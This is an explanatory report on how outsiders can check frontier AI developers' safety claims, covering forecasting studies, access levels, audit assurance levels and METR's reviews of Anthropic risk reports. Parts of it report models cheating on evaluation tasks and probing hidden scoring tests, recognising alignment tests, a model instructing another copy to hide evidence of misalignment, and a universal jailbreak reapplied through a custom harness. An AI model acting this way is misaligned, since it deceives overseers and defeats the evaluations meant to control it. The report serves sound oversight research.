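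The outcome was imprecise because only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. The 95% interval for the success rate in the group with language models runs from about 2% to 13%. Even the top of that range is below the superforecasters' median, so the forecasts for that group were too high even allowing for chance. The result does not rule out a modest benefit from AI.

In the two biological studies, experts underestimated how soon a model would do well on a difficult test and overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. A test result in a developer's system card can therefore be surprisingly high and still be a poor measure of practical danger.

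### Coding scores, task lengths and risk ratings

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median forecast can therefore hide very different opinions.

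In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score any model would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). Later problem sets may be harder, but the institute will count the result as at least 33%, so the forecast for 2026 was too low.

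The error is less striking than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment below the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. The reader added that the earlier leading models had solved one problem each but three different problems between them, so AI systems as a whole had advanced less than the rise in the best single score suggests.

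The Forecasting Research Institute had previously found that both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Its account of the newer survey compares the two groups only in general terms. They usually predict similar progress, and where they differ, the experts tend to expect more. If the experts also expected more progress on the programming question, the superforecasters were further from the result.

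Another question used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

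On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast was already too low, and a horizon 24 minutes longer would put the experts' and superforecasters' medians below the result as well. Those two groups were too close together for this question to show which was better. Some panelists could also have seen the new figure before answering. A measured horizon also depends on how the evaluator scores a model's attempts, and that scoring was disputed for at least one model.

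Forecasts of a developer's own risk ratings come nearer to the subject of safety claims. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. For each question they saw the current score or risk level. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the level it assigned to a category of risk from its models by the end of 2025:

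| Category | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The median forecast was on the correct side of 50% for two of the three questions with an outcome. Its Brier score on those three was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score, but three questions are far too few to measure forecasting skill.

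The same people predicted benchmark results fairly well. Their median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and the best score was 40.7%. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88% and the result was 81%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and models reached 82%. These forecasters generally expected rapid progress, which may explain why they did not guess low on every test, as the institute's panel tended to. The survey did not compare them with a separate group of trained forecasters.

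A correct forecast of a rating does not show that the rating was right. "Yes" in the table means that OpenAI raised the level, so forecasters had to consider the company's incentives as well as its models. Epoch AI suspects that some participants expected OpenAI to understate biological risk. It judges that GPT-5.2 probably gives people with basic training meaningful help towards biological weapons, whereas Active Site found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit. The newer model may well be more useful, but forecasts of OpenAI's announcements cannot establish whether it is.

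### Programmers who thought AI was saving them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts about AI's effect on ordinary work. The trial, run by METR, involved 16 programmers and 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The AI tools were those of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

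With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer. Every group had predicted a saving:

| Who estimated the effect | Estimated change in time | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 58 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
| The programmers, before each task | −24% | 43 points |
| The programmers, after the trial | −20% | 39 points |

The economists and machine-learning experts received a detailed description of the trial, the list of projects and figures on the programmers' earlier use of AI tools. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction, and about a third up to $100. They could see that the programmers had long experience and were working on large, familiar projects, two conditions that Becker and colleagues think contributed to the slowdown. The machine-learning experts did not predict the result any better than the economists.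 The trial did not include superforecasters.

The programmers came closer, but even after using the tools they believed that AI had saved them time. Still, their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with and without AI. AI also caused no slowdown on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. They could tell where AI would help more or less, but they were wrong about whether it helped overall. A judge of safety claims could have the same weakness, ranking models sensibly by risk while misjudging how risky they all are.

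The measured effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) has since published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten programmers from the original trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For 47 new participants, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives an overall speed-up of 6% and estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

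METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record their time.

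METR now thinks it likely that AI speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025. The experts' original forecasts were still wrong, because they concerned the older tools, but they were wrong about one setting at one time, which limits what anyone should infer from them. A reader who took the 19% slowdown as a lasting fact about AI would probably have been underestimating how much it helps programmers within a year.

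### Predicting a result and judging a document

After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters in the laboratory study the outcome, the forecasters had to decide how much one trial should change their view of the danger. This is closer to an assessor's work than predicting the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Although the trial had a definite result, there is no established correct answer for what people should have concluded from it.

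The same difficulty arises with evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR (2025) reports significant disagreement about what measurements of this ability imply. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters to predict the consequences under several hypothetical conditions. Answers to such questions can show where people disagree, but researchers cannot score them unless the conditions occur.

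A reader can find some weaknesses in a document without predicting anything. Developers have used staff surveys to estimate how much AI speeds up their research, and METR (2026) notes that the surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the results depended on the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but questions about the value of their work gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not very important.

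METR distrusts even the lower figures, partly because programmers in its 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. A reported tripling of speed is therefore not proof that research is moving three times as fast. When staff overestimate the benefit of AI, their company looks closer to a threshold for accelerated research than it is. A survey that finds a small speed-up is thus better evidence that the company is below the threshold than a survey that finds a large speed-up is that the company has crossed it.

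Researchers could measure this kind of judgment directly by giving assessors a mix of sound safety documents and documents with planted errors, then scoring how well each assessor told them apart.

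## What each level of access to the developer's evidence allows

An assessor who suspects an error in a safety document usually needs the evidence behind the document to confirm it. Research on published science gives a rough idea of what happens when such evidence is missing. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, describe the part of SCORE that repeated published analyses, for which only 24% of papers had data available. Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

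| What the analysts had | Papers tested | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 88% | 75% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 73% | 43% |
| Data rebuilt from the original sources | 40 | 38% | 11% |

These figures come from the accepted manuscript, which covers 145 papers instead of the 143 in the published version. "Approximately" means within 15% of the original numbers, and within 0.05 for p-values.

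The rows contain different papers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sharing data. Political scientists and economists shared their data most often, and their papers also reproduced more often. Authors who post their code may also be more careful. The 50-percentage-point gap between the top and bottom rows therefore probably overstates what sharing would do for any one paper. Rebuilding a dataset also involves many small choices, so when the numbers don't match, the mistake may be the analyst's rather than the authors'.

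Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, could recover data for only 30% of 560 papers. Where the data were usable and the analysis was clear, they estimate that about 96% of results agreed with the published ones. Most failures to reproduce results came from missing or incomplete data.

Data alone may not be enough to check a developer's claims. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* covers 25 psychology articles whose authors had posted their data. Analysts reproduced the key numbers for nine articles unaided and for six more with the original authors' help. The main obstacle was unclear descriptions of the analysis. An assessor who receives a developer's raw logs will probably also need to talk to the staff who produced them.

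### When the developer picks the result

Missing evidence does more damage when the party that holds it decides which parts to release. An invented case shows how much. Suppose that a safe system passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. An outsider starts by thinking that the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the results of different tests are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

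belief that the system is safe = P(evidence if safe) / (P(evidence if safe) + P(evidence if unsafe))

If the developer names one test in advance and the system passes it, the belief rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If the system passes five tests out of five, the two probabilities of that result are 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and 0.5⁵ = 0.031, and the belief rises to 95%.

Now suppose that the developer runs five tests and publishes one pass. It can do so whenever the system passes at least once. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 for a safe system and 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969 for an unsafe one, so the belief barely moves:

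| What the outsider learns | Belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One pass, chosen by the developer from five tests | 51% |
| One pass on a test named in advance | 64% |
| Five passes out of five | 95% |
| Four passes out of five | 68% |
| Three passes out of five | 19% |

If a developer publishes a test because the system passed it, a reader who assumes the test was chosen in advance will be 64% confident in the safety claim when the evidence supports only 51%. If the system passed only three of five tests in all, the reader's estimate is much further off, even though the published result is true.

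The developer could fix this without revealing trade secrets by naming its tests beforehand or showing an assessor a list of every test it ran. An outsider who designs and runs their own test also avoids the problem, if they are free to publish the result.

The 95% figure depends on the tests being independent. If all five share a flaw, so that a system passes either all or none, five passes provide no more evidence than one. Tests of the same model often share a harness and a scoring method, so five real passes would usually provide more evidence than one independent pass but less than five.

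### From public text to training records

A reader who has only the published text can catch bad reasoning but not false measurements. Anyone who can use the released model can also refute some claims about it. For example, if a developer claims that its safeguards block every request of a certain kind, a single request that gets through disproves the claim, though even a thousand blocked requests would not be enough to confirm it. Such testing is possible only after release, and it covers only the public product, which may differ from the versions the company uses internally.

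An assessor with an early version of the model can test claims about its capabilities while the company can still delay the release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's practice of sharing early versions to the launch of GPT-4. Test results apply to the product only if the company releases the same version or a very similar one, and an assessor with no other access has to take the company's word for that.

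Testing a model without its safeguards lets an assessor distinguish inability from refusal. If the public version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, that is evidence about its safeguards but very little evidence about its knowledge. To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, an assessor needs a version that tries to answer. Testing the model both with and without safeguards also shows how much protection they add. According to OpenAI, outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosecurity have tested its models both ways.

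OpenAI also invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request. The specialists rated how much the models' guidance would help each of two groups, experts like themselves and novices. These ratings can reflect practical details that a fixed test misses. However, virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial, so specialists' ratings of help to novices are weaker evidence than a measured result.

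Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Assessors who can read it can look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn the skill. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which would reassure an assessor who saw only the answers. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without the incentive. The model might therefore behave differently in a situation it believed was real.

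A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because a company could train a model to keep anything alarming out of its reasoning. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credits the company for avoiding such training. An assessor can't confirm this from the model's outputs, and would have to either see the training records or trust the company.

Internal documents and interviews are the main way to check claims about the company's own conduct, such as whether it followed its safety policy before a release. They can also reveal tests that the company ran but did not report, and incidents that outsiders could not have observed. For example, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which models tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. In some, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

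Outsiders can also review documents about a test they cannot run themselves. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Before releasing the models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major developers could repeat this, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The reviewers could find flaws in the method, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run it as described.

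Access to training records and data is the deepest level. With it, an assessor could check whether the answers to a test were in the model's training data, whether the company trained the model in ways it said it avoided, and whether it carried out large training runs it never disclosed. Records of how the company used its computing hardware are especially helpful for finding undisclosed runs, because a secret run would leave a lot of computing time unexplained.

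### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The same access can serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment, which an assessor can do in three ways. First, the assessor can rerun the developer's tests, concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. This can expose coding errors, biased scoring, and scores that change when a prompt is slightly reworded. Second, the assessor can review the test design, asking, for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A design review can find flaws in the test itself but not mistakes in how it was run. Third, the assessor can do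 a holistic review, following the argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion and looking for weak steps.

In a robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. The Forum uses "robustness" more broadly than the SCORE programme does, and much of this work is closer to checking replicability.

Supplementation means the developer borrows expertise or staff for its own assessment. According to the Forum, developers do this more to design specialised tests or add capacity at busy times than to have their claims evaluated. A system card that mentions "external testing" could mean any of the three, so a reader should find out which before giving the company credit for independent scrutiny.

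### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Length and typical access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, safeguards on and off, chain of thought, a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
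| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some model internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant decisions as staff make them | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
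| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged that assessors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, would be ready for AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

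AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors are expected to catch cherry-picked results. At AAL-1, assessors can trust the tests they run themselves, but they cannot tell whether a passing result the developer published came from its only test or the best of five. This limitation matters most for claims that rest mainly on the developer's own experiments.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 fairly well. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the raw chain of thought, and a version of the model it calls "railfree" (presumably one without the usual safeguards). It also provided a harness setup guide and written answers to METR's questions about its key safety claims.

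The four levels are a proposal based on auditing in other industries and on its authors' judgement. Nobody has measured how many real problems auditors find at one level that they would have missed at another. Each level also combines several things, including document access and time, and an assessor may have AAL-2 documents but only a few weeks to read them.

### Security objections to wider access

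Developers have a serious security reason to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. Someone who gets a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and someone who learns enough about its training may be able to build a similar model. An assessor's stolen password or forgotten account could give an attacker a way in.

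In at least one clear case, outside access was followed by a leak. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers a copy of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and many of their other examples don't involve assessors. Their severity ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft.

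Security risks differ too much between types of access to treat "access" as one thing. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to modify a model's internals as the riskiest overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. They rate the risk of theft as high for permission to read the weights. They give the lowest overall risk ratings to sending the model queries and to seeing the developer's test data and results.

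Security is therefore a fairly weak reason to withhold the full list of tests and results, which would let an assessor detect cherry-picking. A leaked report of failed safeguards could help an attacker, but the risk that someone might steal the weights would not easily justify withholding test records.

Other industries already use most of the proposed protections. Assessors can work on the company's premises or on company-controlled devices, with passwords that expire automatically. The company can keep the weights inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where an assessor can run approved analyses without copying the contents. Contracts can require assessors to delete data and report breaches. In company mergers, "clean teams" examine a rival's secrets and keep them from colleagues who could exploit them, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits.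 They also describe a trial of secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Some protections against theft could weaken the assessment by showing the developer how its model is tested. Hurel and colleagues want assessors' sessions logged and their queries reviewed for patterns, which would help detect theft. Brundage and colleagues want to stop the developer from watching the tests, because a company that knows the questions can prepare its next model for them. One compromise would be to give the logs to a security team or outside body that is barred from sharing them with the people who train the models.

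### Government testers and the effort behind a score

Governments have set up institutes that test models too. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the government refocused the center's work on national security. Government testers may be particularly useful where the danger involves classified knowledge, since, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, developers may lack the data or expertise for such tests.

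Results from the UK institute, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, show that a score depends on the tester's effort as well as the model. In one evaluation, models attacked simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Even an accurate report of the test at the smaller budget would have understated what the models could do.

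In the other, the institute's experts tried to bypass GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that reapplied the method whenever the safeguards blocked a step. Someone typing requests one at a time might have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger. The finding refuted any claim that the safeguards would stop a skilled and determined attacker. A failure to find a jailbreak would have supported only a claim about attackers with similar skill and time.

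OpenAI published the playbook in May 2026 to explain what evaluators should do about such problems. It separates three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different test:

- A claim about what a model can do needs the strongest realistic harness and budget, because a weak setup makes the model look less capable than it is.
- A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, and either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance.
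- A claim about safeguards needs the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

A test that suits one claim can be wrong for another. For example, METR measures time horizons with a few standard harnesses so that models can be compared, but a specially built harness might improve any one model's performance. OpenAI recommends reporting a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the money for testing runs out.

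The playbook also lists five ways a score can mislead. A model may inflate its score by finding a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task, or by having seen the answers in training. Refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging usually lower the score. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for all five and report how the cases they found affected the result.

This advice is sound, and following much of it would make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, which suggests that it isn't self-serving. OpenAI does ask evaluators to test its models at least once in Codex, its own coding tool. That minimum is reasonable because customers use Codex, but assessors also need to be free to choose harnesses that the developer did not suggest.

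The playbook's largest gap is that it doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which make up most of the eight claims in Anthropic's August risk report. An assessor can't simply find the strongest setup and report the score, because these claims concern what a model is inclined to do when nobody is trying to elicit the behaviour.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that assessors may learn little from a score even when they have good access to the model. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and used the results to estimate its time horizon at 50% success.

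METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret scoring tests contained.

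The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for skills that the tasks were not meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and it biases the sample if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise solve. The two higher estimates are far longer than any task in the test, so they are extrapolations.

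METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Deeper access to the model would not have shown METR which rule to use. Tasks with fewer bugs to exploit would have helped more. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who worded them differently might have seen less cheating from the same model.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had a smaller version of the same problem. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated its time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that came from shortcuts. A single time-horizon figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the evaluator disqualified.

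METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures, which METR could do little to check with its test.

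On the risk of misalignment, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported similar conduct inside the company. METR reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring catches this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. That inference is weaker for a model that is better at hiding what it does. METR says it might become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could be better behaved or could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that tests before release cannot distinguish these two possibilities, and that an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

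## Outside review of risk reports and incidents

After METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the main questions about that model were still matters of judgement. When a developer defends its judgement in a risk report, an outside reviewer can check each step of the argument without running tests. METR has done this for a series of Anthropic's reports since 2025.

### How a review proceeds

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties it might later have under its policy, along with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

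METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review process that began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that marked the passages it planned to redact. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received the internal review, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold.

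METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, such as that the company had not trained the model to keep suspicious reasoning out of its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can help, because Anthropic had not caught the problem before METR asked.

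METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview could easily miss them. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each new model.

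A reviewer who has seen the full text can tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR asks what the company removed, whether its stated reasons are accurate, whether they outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements. In 2025 METR accepted Anthropic's redactions. But its own verdict relied on redacted material about differences between models, so it asked for a summary of that material, and Anthropic added some detail.

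The review centers on a list of the developer's main claims. For each one, METR judges whether the developer presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion, while a critical one would make METR disagree with that conclusion.

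The developer can revise its report in response to a review. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. In 2026, METR (2026) began to publish two reviews of the same report, one of the text it first received and one of the revision. It recommends the first review, which shows readers the problems the developer has since fixed.

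### The reviews compared

METR followed the pilot with its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report separately, with the misalignment review dated October 20 and the automated research review dated November 5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had rated both risks "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the material behind the November review.

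| Published | Anthropic's claim | Non-public material | METR's verdict | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted draft, internal review, test samples, checklist answers, one interview | Agreed | The model might pursue misaligned aims without putting them in its written reasoning |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted draft, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed | The model may recognise alignment tests; weak evidence about the limits of its abilities |
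| May 8, 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring of the pace of research | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Reliance on a survey of 16 staff; no account of faster progress without full automation |
| November 5, 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and models are below the company's threshold | Private version of the report and other internal data | Agreed on the risk; thought models might have crossed the threshold | The public report understated how much research had sped up |

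METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all four. That record alone is weak evidence that the claims were true, because a reviewer who always agreed would have the same record. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a reviewer who endorses 95% of true claims endorses it. The reader's estimate should rise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, if the reviewer also endorses 60% of false claims, and to 90% if the reviewer endorses only 10% of them. Nobody has measured how often METR endorses false claims.

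The ratings of individual claims are more informative. Across the first three reviews, METR rated 36 claims, agreeing with 28, mostly agreeing with six and remaining uncertain about two. It found significant problems in the reasoning for 3 of 16 claims in October 2025, 7 of 15 in March and 3 of 5 in May. METR chose which claims to rate, so these shares are only a rough guide, but they show that it could accept a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it.

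In March, for example, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain because it expected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

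Anthropic told METR in private answers that a test of the model's ability to carry out a hidden task had flaws, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that the report's other experiments had undetected mistakes.

METR did not review the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. It said it had not examined in depth how automated research in those fields compares with AI research because it lacks the expertise. It also lists no review of the August report's section on these weapons.

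### The May review

In the February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not fully automate AI research and the automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work no longer helped much with the first claim, because its models already scored near the top of them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to support that claim.

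The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven participants thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

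METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether everyone put the chance at 40% or at 1%, though only 1% would support a claim that the risk is very low. The survey's title named the capability level at issue, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards low answers. METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their work, given how far the programmers in its own trial had overestimated their time savings.

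The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic said that the five had misread the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other eleven may have misread it too, in a way that made the model look weaker, but nobody asked them. METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, saw no sign of strong pressure in them, and called this a minor issue.

METR had more serious doubts about the structure of the argument. It thought the automation of AI research probably would be an early sign of automation elsewhere, but Anthropic had assumed this without arguing for it. METR also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough. Research could speed up enormously and bring the same dangers if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

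These objections concern whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, not whether the conclusion was true. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any relevant science.

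METR's additional evidence, that months had passed without reports of automation, is fairly strong evidence about what customers can do with a model, but weaker evidence about what a company can do by running it with far more computing power. It also came too late to justify what Anthropic wrote in February. A developer that reaches a correct conclusion by a weak argument may reach a wrong one by similar reasoning when its next model is more capable.

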